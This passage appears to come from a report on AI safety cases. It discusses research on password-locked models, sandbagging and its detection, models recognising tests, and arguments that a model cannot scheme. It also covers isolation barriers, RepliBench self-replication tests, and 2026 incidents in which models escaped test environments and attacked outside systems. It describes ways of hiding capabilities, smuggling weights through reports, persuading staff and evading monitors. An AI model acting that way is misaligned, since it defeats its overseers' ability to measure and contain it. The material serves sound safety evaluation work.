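Testers can't normally tell whether a model that failed a test has a hidden ability, so Greenblatt and colleagues built models that they knew had one. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then trained these locked models further without the password, and compared the results with what the models could do when given it.

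The main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

| Further training | Ability recovered |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations, programs and mathematics | Most of it, often from a single example |
| Good demonstrations, multiple-choice questions | Most of it, after a few hundred examples |
| Good demonstrations, explaining mistakes in code | A quick improvement that stopped well short |
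| Demonstrations from a mediocre model | Often far short, however many examples |
| Rewards for correct answers, model sometimes right | Most of it on programs and explanations |
| Rewards for correct answers, model's output random | None |

Training on one example restored much of the model's performance because the model already had the skill and the example only had to trigger its use. Multiple-choice questions probably took more examples because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject also tended to restore ability in others, even when each subject had its own password.

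The results with mediocre demonstrations matter most for real safety tests. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, became better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their own hidden level of ability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for weapons and cyberattack skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If Claude 3 had been hiding an ability that the earlier version lacked, this training might not have revealed it.

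Good demonstrations can also teach a method that doesn't suit the model. The locked models that explained mistakes in code had learned their best performance by imitating a strong model trained with reinforcement learning. Imitating the reference explanations didn't fully restore that performance. The researchers recovered almost all of it by using demonstrations from the strong model, but a real tester wouldn't have those demonstrations.

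Reinforcement learning requires only a way to recognise correct answers, not demonstrations. In one version, the model answered 640 problems in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers from each round. A locked model that is right once in 100 attempts would produce about six correct answers in the first round for training to reinforce, whereas one that is right once in 100,000 attempts would probably produce none in all 32,000. Consistent with this, the method did worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that could solve hardly any of the problems. This also supports Clymer and colleagues' preference for demonstrations.

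### What the experiment supports

The results support one of the five subclaims of an inability argument, that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, when good demonstrations exist, the tested task resembles the demonstrated ones, and the model can imitate the demonstrations. E, the elicitation shortfall introduced earlier, can be very large before this fine-tuning and is usually small afterwards.

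Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning might work for abilities people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known kinds of software flaw, but object that nobody can demonstrate an ability that exceeds human skill or an attack nobody has thought of. Greenblatt and colleagues note the same limit. It rarely matters for a model far below human level, because experts can demonstrate everything the model might be able to do. A wide margin therefore makes the fine-tuning test more trustworthy and leaves more room for its errors. The limit can still matter if a model's abilities are uneven. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological dangers that people miss. Such a model could do this while being mediocre at everything else.

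Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether training recovers abilities that the right prompt could have revealed. Their results also don't show how much a model would gain from tools and other scaffolding. Better scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%.

### Why a locked model differs from a model that chooses to hide

A password-locked model follows a simple rule that its makers trained into it. It has no reason to hide its abilities and doesn't try to keep them hidden. A model that deliberately underperformed might reason about each new situation, including the training meant to expose it. If it were capable enough, it might avoid ever producing the correct answers that reinforcement learning needs. Greenblatt and colleagues list this among the ways their results could be too optimistic.

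Their method may also have made the hidden skills unusually easy to recover. The locking itself trained the models to do well on exactly these tasks whenever the password was present, so a little more training may have been enough to restore that performance without the password. The lock might also have been shallow, because the researchers added it after the models' main training. They checked this on a toy problem, using models with only 18 million parameters that had been locked from the start of training. Restoring the ability took two to four times as many examples, which is still not many. This is reassuring about locks that form early in training, but results from such small models can't show how a scheming model would behave.

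Password-locked models may be harder to catch in one respect than models that underperform on purpose. They don't reason about hiding their abilities, so a tester who reads their written reasoning will find no sign of hiding, whereas a model that plans to underperform might write the plan down.

### Finding a sandbagger is harder than making it perform

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., December 2025) reports a contest between two teams of researchers. The attacking team prepared five models from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. It used password-locking to make two of them underperform on some tests, imitating sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The defending team had to work out which were which.

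The defenders classified only one of the five models correctly after 160 hours of work in which they were not allowed to train the models. They missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as underperforming. They then worked for another 80 hours with training allowed and found the model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified two or three correctly on average.

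The same contest supports the use of fine-tuning. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every underperforming model. The improvement was poor evidence of sandbagging, because the training sometimes improved the harmless models too. But an inability argument doesn't depend on knowing why a score was low. If training raises a harmless model's score, the developer uses the higher score as the measured capability.

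Training the models on tasks where they were not underperforming did not restore their performance on tasks where they were. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on some subjects restored ability in others, but the model had been underperforming in the training subjects too. A developer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a model on harmless chemistry would expose a hidden ability to help with weapons. Someone has to write at least a few correct demonstrations of a task close to the dangerous one.

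Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, but warn that locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform strategically. They also couldn't estimate how often the method would fail, because they had so few models and only one defending team.

Other researchers have looked for signs of sandbagging in the answers themselves. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) adapted a method for detecting faked memory loss. Somebody who guesses on 100 questions with four options gets about 25 right. Somebody who gets only 10 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, since guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a thousand tries. But when told to underperform, the small models in the study favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding correct answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional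 Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave 58% of its answers to just two of the options. An examiner would notice that pattern, but a more capable model would probably underperform in less obvious ways.

A tester with access to a model's internal workings has more information to work with. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that switching off the components whose connections changed most during sandbagging recovered more of the hidden ability and hardly affected honest performance. More generally, *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that a tester can recognise underperformance only by comparing a model's performance with its true ability, which the tester may not know.

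### Models that recognise a test

To underperform only on tests, a model would have to recognise them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 746 AI interactions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

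These figures measure what models can do when asked directly, but not how often a model considers the question unprompted. On that, Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. They also cite work in which training meant only to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3 produced this kind of reasoning, so a developer can get such a model without intending to. Models may recognise tests without mentioning it, so these percentages are lower bounds too.

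A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises one study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and another that found recognising a test and acting on that recognition to be separate abilities. But OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which measure how a model chooses to behave. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

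This problem affects capability tests less than alignment tests, because a model that recognises a test will usually still try to pass it. The danger is a model that both recognises the test and has a reason to fail it. There is now good evidence that current models can recognise tests, but much less that they deliberately fail dangerous-capability tests outside experiments designed to encourage it.

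### Arguing that a model is too weak to scheme

Fine-tuning is one way to deal with a model that might underperform deliberately. Another is to argue that the model isn't capable of such a plan. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, set out how a developer could do this. They break the risk from scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, into three factors:

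P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes the harm, if it schemes)

A developer who argues that a model is unable to scheme is arguing that the first factor is low. If it is close to zero, the developer doesn't need to know much about the other two. For example, with invented values of 1%, 30% and 20%, the product is 0.06%. Raising the first factor to 50% makes the product 3%.

Balesni and colleagues think a model needs two abilities to scheme. Given a goal, it must be able to realise that somebody with opposing goals oversees it and can stop it. It must then be able to choose and carry out a response, such as playing along for now, evading or disabling the oversight, or changing the overseers' goals. They also distinguish models by whether this reasoning would appear openly in the model's output, appear there in disguised form, or take place entirely inside the model.

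It seems circular to argue from a failed test that a model lacks the abilities it would need to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. The failure is good evidence only if the model tried, and a model that can scheme might not have. The developer can't reply that the model is too weak to fake a failure, because the test was meant to prove that. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote, where they rule out using inability to sandbag as a premise when testing for the abilities that sandbagging requires.

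An example with invented figures shows how little the failed test adds by itself. Before testing, a developer thinks there is a 75% chance that the model can't scheme, a 20% chance that it can but would take the test honestly, and a 5% chance that it can and would fake a failure. When the model fails, that rules out the second possibility, so the probability that it is faking rises slightly, to 5/80, or about 6%. Suppose the developer then fine-tunes the model on good demonstrations, which would expose a faker 90% of the time. If the model still fails, the probability that it is faking falls to about 0.7%.

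### How a wide margin breaks the circle

The other way to lower that figure is to have strong reasons, before the scheming test begins, to think the model can't fake anything. To underperform strategically, a model has to recognise the test, work out that a low score would serve its goal, and give consistently bad answers without being detected. GPT-2 could not reliably work out what a pronoun referred to. It was also weak at tasks unrelated to danger, including predicting the next word, which was all it was trained to do. To fake that weakness, it would have had to hold back throughout training, while its weights were repeatedly adjusted to improve its predictions.

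A wide margin on scheming tests alone does not show that a model is incapable of scheming, because a capable schemer could deliberately score zero as easily as it could narrowly fail. The developer also needs evidence from outside those tests that the model is weak across the board, including on ordinary work where it has no apparent reason to hide its skill.

This reply stops working well before a model could cause a catastrophe, because faking a low score is much easier than carrying out a long, secret plan. On the invented scale used earlier, causing the harm requires 60 points. Suppose faking a test requires only 30. If a model scores 25, and we allow 10 points for weak elicitation and 5 for measurement error, its true level could be as high as 40. That is still far below 60, if the allowances are large enough. But a model at 40 could fake its score, so the allowances may be far too small.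 A model that scored 10 would not have this problem, because its true level would be at most 25, which is below the 30 needed to fake a test.

Published results suggest that leading models passed the lower of these levels some time ago. Taylor and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which leading models could adjust their performance to resemble that of weaker systems. These studies don't show that the models want to underperform, but an inability argument depends on whether they can.

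### A real case with a narrow margin

Google DeepMind has published an argument of this kind for real models. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic awareness of its own situation and a skill at stealth that few people have. They built 11 tests of awareness and 5 of stealth. In a typical awareness test, the model has to find and change a setting in its own software that blocks its task. In one stealth test, the model secretly tries to get a person to choose the less qualified of two job applicants.

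The argument holds as long as a model passes fewer than 9 of the awareness tests or fewer than 4 of the stealth tests. The models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 3 awareness tests and 2 stealth tests, so the margin was reasonable for awareness but only two tests for stealth. On the job-applicant test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller model did at least as well as human researchers. People chose the wrong applicant in up to 56% of trials, but almost always chose correctly when they had no assistant. Phuong and colleagues call the exact cut-offs "inevitably somewhat arbitrary", and some of their human comparison scores came from only five people.

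DeepMind brought out the models' abilities only by prompting, the method that password-locking defeats most easily. Six reviewers led by Stephen Barrett objected to this indirectly in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found no proof that the models weren't sandbagging, and judged the results only weak evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the relevant abilities in real use. The more aware a model is of its situation, the better it could recognise these tests, so a low awareness score can't by itself rule out deliberate failure.

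The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, most of it within 45 minutes. Both were accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. They show how much damage one accepted change can cause, though they don't show that a scheming model could cause such damage without stealth.

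Balesni and colleagues described a hypothetical case in which the argument fails outright. An AI developer prepares training data for other models using an agent that can do 6 to 8 hours of a research engineer's work. The developer fine-tunes the agent on half of the scheming tests, then evaluates it on the other half. The agent passes most of the tests of open scheming and shows some ability to disguise its reasoning, so the developer can't claim that it is unable to scheme. Balesni and colleagues expected agents of this ability by early 2026. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a similar measure, suggests that they were roughly right.

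Without this argument, a developer can try to monitor the model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back. Google DeepMind plans to rely on this once its models can scheme, according to *Evaluating and monitoring for AI scheming*. Monitoring works best while a model has to write out its plans. Balesni and colleagues thought that monitoring would be much harder to justify if a model disguised its reasoning, and that nobody could yet show monitoring was reliable for a model that could scheme without writing anything down.

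## An isolated system: what confinement adds to the argument

A developer who can't show that a model is too weak to scheme can still limit what the model can reach. Clymer and colleagues call the control argument based on this limit "isolation." The developer argues that the system can affect the world only through a few intended channels, and that it can't cause a catastrophe through them. Their example is an "air gapped" system (one without a network connection) that interacts only with a few trusted developers.

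Like every control argument, isolation requires secure weights, so nobody can make an isolation argument for an open-weight model.

### Two margins

Each claim has its own margin. The barrier margin is how far the system is from being able to escape. The channel margin is how far it is from being able to cause a catastrophe through the channels it is allowed to use. A red team can estimate both by attempting what the system might try. It has some advantages over the system, since it knows about countermeasures that the system doesn't, can repeat an attack until it works, and can use AI to help. Clymer and colleagues expect that red teaming may be enough for moderately capable systems, but perhaps not for systems that could devise escape plans beyond anything the red team has considered.

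A wide margin on one claim can't make up for a false claim about the other. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the barrier fails during the deployment window and a 2% chance that the system would then cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that, while the barrier holds, the chance of a catastrophe through the permitted channels is 0.01%. With these invented figures, the total risk is

(5% × 2%) + (95% × 0.01%) ≈ 0.11%.

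That total is slightly above 0.1%, the acceptable level that Clymer and colleagues use as an example. Making the permitted channels perfectly safe would lower the total only to 0.10%, while halving the chance that the barrier fails would lower it to 0.06%. But if the risk through the permitted channels were 1%, even a perfect barrier would leave the total at 1%.

The 2% is the risk from an unconfined system. If it were close to zero, the developer would have an inability argument and wouldn't need a barrier. Developers mostly turn to isolation once the inability argument has become doubtful, so they can't assume an escaped system will be harmless.

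The barrier margin is also valid only if the barrier exists as designed, because it compares the system's skill with the skill needed to get past that design. If somebody has left a connection open, getting out takes almost no skill, so the capability threshold T is close to zero. More tests of the model won't reveal the open connection, because the mistake is in the description of the model's surroundings.

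### Two trusted readers, or the internet

Suppose a company uses a model to look for faults in its software. In the confined version, the model runs on a computer without a network connection. Two trusted employees bring it code and read its reports, and each can read about 50,000 words (300,000 characters) a day.

One danger is that the model could hide a copy of its own weights in the reports. If the weights take up a terabyte (10^12 bytes) and each character carries one byte, sending them at 600,000 characters a day would take about 4,600 years. An internet connection that carries a gigabyte a second would send them in about 17 minutes.

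The channel margin is enormous for this danger but much smaller for others. Persuading an employee to copy a file may take only a few sentences. The model could also recommend a change that introduces a new fault, and the readers might miss it. If they run the model's code on a networked computer, they open a channel that the safety argument doesn't cover. The company has to decide whether employees may run the code or only read it.

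In the other version, the model has internet tools. If 1,000 copies each take an action every 10 seconds, they take 8.6 million actions a day. Two people who each check one action every 30 seconds for eight hours can review 1,920 of them, about 0.02%. The channel claim now has to cover almost anything someone can do online, so it is nearly as hard to defend as the inability argument that isolation was supposed to replace.

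The confined version is safer but can do less. It can't look up whether anyone has already reported a fault, test a repair on a live service, or produce more output than two people can read.

### Strong, but for limited uses

Clymer and colleagues rate isolation "strong" on practicality and on maximum strength. They rate its scalability "weak" in the summary but "moderate" in the heading above the explanation. The explanation fits "weak" better. A moderate rating requires that isolated systems be able to automate half of all cognitive tasks, and they can't because most of those tasks involve interacting with the world.

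This rating measures how useful a system can be while the argument still holds, not how intelligent it can be. An isolated model could do outstanding mathematics, with two people checking its proofs, but it could not run a sales department.

Clymer and colleagues give no reasons for the strength rating that are specific to isolation. They refer to their general discussion of control arguments, where the only example of a wide margin is that GPT-4 "appears to be far from being able to exfiltrate its weights", which means copying them to a computer outside the developer's control. They cite no test of this ability and don't say how far GPT-4 was from having it.

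The claim was probably true in March 2024, but it supports less than the rating suggests. It concerns a barrier around the weights, whereas GPT-4 was in public use and not isolated. It also doesn't cover human thieves, who don't need the model's help. It describes one model at one time, so it can't support a strong rating for isolating more capable models.

### Tests of self-replication

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) provided some of the best evidence available at the time. The four agents tested completed only the easiest of 12 tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones.

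Kinniment and colleagues wrote that their tests could not rule out these abilities in near-future agents. The tests gave little assurance about next-generation models with 100 times as much effective computation, unless developers also tested those models partway through training. They also expected that fine-tuning existing models could produce much more competent agents, even if the training did not target these abilities. The results were therefore good evidence about the four agents as built, but weaker evidence about other agents that somebody could have built from the same models.

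The margin shrank quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes results on RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of skills a model would need to replicate itself. The tasks include passing identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the tests, the best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

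AISI nevertheless thought that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions. The tests are simplified, and in a real attempt a model would have to complete several steps in a row without anybody noticing. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and keep their access. AISI had also seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

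Because the steps come in sequence, the chance of completing all of them can grow much faster than the score on each. Suppose replication takes four independent steps. A model with a 5% chance at each step completes all four about 0.0006% of the time, and a model with a 60% chance at each does so 13% of the time. A 12-fold rise in the success rate on each step therefore produces about a 20,000-fold rise for the whole sequence. The true figure for 2025 was probably well below 13%, since models were weaker at the later steps and the calculation ignores the risk of detection. Still, a developer who relies on a long sequence of difficult steps should expect the margin to disappear faster than the individual scores suggest.

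AISI designed RepliBench partly to support inability arguments. By summer 2025, such an argument had to rest mostly on the later steps.

RepliBench uses simulated services where possible instead of a particular company's network. It can't establish a barrier margin for that company, so a developer also has to test its own barrier.

### When the barrier claim was false

To find out what dangerous things a model can do, evaluators often switch off the safeguards that would protect the public, so the test environment has to contain the model. In 2026, four companies found that environments they had thought were closed were not.

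- OpenAI assumed that its controls would keep models off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests, but in July the models got past those controls and compromised outside systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
- Anthropic assumed that a test environment run with Irregular, an Israeli testing company, had no internet access, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it did.
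- Google's Gemini was supposed to attack only a fictional company in a test in May, but the environment was open to the internet because of a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.
- Meta's models also reached outside systems from a misconfigured environment that was supposed to contain them, according to OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026).

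OpenAI's July incident is the only one of these four in which models overcame a working barrier, since the barrier had been left open in the other three. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* reports that Meta said its case did not involve a sandbox escape, meaning a breakout from an isolated test environment. OpenAI was also among the companies that disclosed an incident linked to Irregular, so it had both kinds of problem.

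The two kinds of failure require different evidence. OpenAI had tested and validated its environment, but the models still got out. This suggests that the barrier's margin was much narrower than OpenAI had believed, and that its testers could not match its models at finding ways out. The same barrier will provide less margin as models improve.

Reaching the internet through a misconfiguration is little evidence of capability, since a weak model can use an open connection too. Misconfigurations are also easy to overlook, because most models given an opening don't use it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six in which it had reached real organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. If every run had carried the same risk, someone watching 10,000 of them would have had a 65% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The earliest of these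 incidents happened in April, and Anthropic discovered them in July. A long record without incidents is therefore poor evidence that a barrier exists, and checking the connection directly is better and usually takes much less work.

Anthropic and Irregular also seem to have described the same tests differently. Anthropic wrote that a misunderstanding between them left internet access available. Freestone (2026) reports in *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* that, by Irregular's account, the models were permitted internet access but went beyond the intended scope. If both accounts are accurate, Anthropic was relying on the models being cut off from the internet, while Irregular was relying on them to attack only the right targets. To write a safety case, the companies would have had to state which claim the tests depended on, and somebody could then have checked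 it.

An incident that AISI reported in August shows how the channel claim can fail even when no barrier does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for the test, so the internet was a permitted channel.

OpenAI had evidence against its barrier claim weeks before the July breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says an internal team observed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a security problem in early July did not understand what it meant for containment. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors continuously check whether a safety case still holds and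 revoke approval if new evidence invalidates it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to repair the barrier and justify it again before relying on isolation after May.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and added an automated monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task, and alerts a person. Its partners must now verify before every test that the environment is closed, try to find weaknesses in it, and tell the model which targets are off limits.

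Anthropic searched recent tests run with its own sandbox tools and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none of these had led to outside systems being compromised. For Anthropic, at least, checking configurations was more urgent than strengthening the boundary.

OpenAI said in August that it was building more isolated test environments and network controls that would keep one compromised component from giving access to the internet. It also began requiring monitors that read a model's reasoning during all reinforcement learning and during all tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they must pause the activity.

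Google said it had worked with Irregular on changes to Irregular's testing. Irregular said it had fixed all known problems on its side, which should include the one that affected Meta.

Layers of defence help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two barriers fails 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.04% of the time. If one in ten failures of the first barrier has a cause that also disables the second, both fail at least 0.2% of the time, or at least five times as often. OpenAI is trying to remove such shared causes with its plan to prevent a single compromise from opening the whole network. Outsiders can't yet tell how well it has succeeded.

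OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from the incident, and the models had written down much of what they were doing. The estimate is weaker evidence that monitoring would catch a model that disguises its reasoning.

Some of the other improvements concern behaviour. OpenAI found that running models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during these tests more than 100-fold. Anthropic admitted that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release checks, and it has added tests of how a model behaves when a task has no permitted solution. These measures may well prevent incidents, but they support a trustworthiness argument and don't widen either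 isolation margin, because a model that doesn't try to leave may still be able to.

Isolation also makes some tests less informative. Anthropic now wants cybersecurity tests to run without internet access by default, but accepts that some may need internet access to show what a model can do in realistic conditions. For those tests, it plans to work with outside evaluators to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets. The safety of such a test depends on how quickly monitoring can detect and stop the model, since there is no barrier between the model and the internet.
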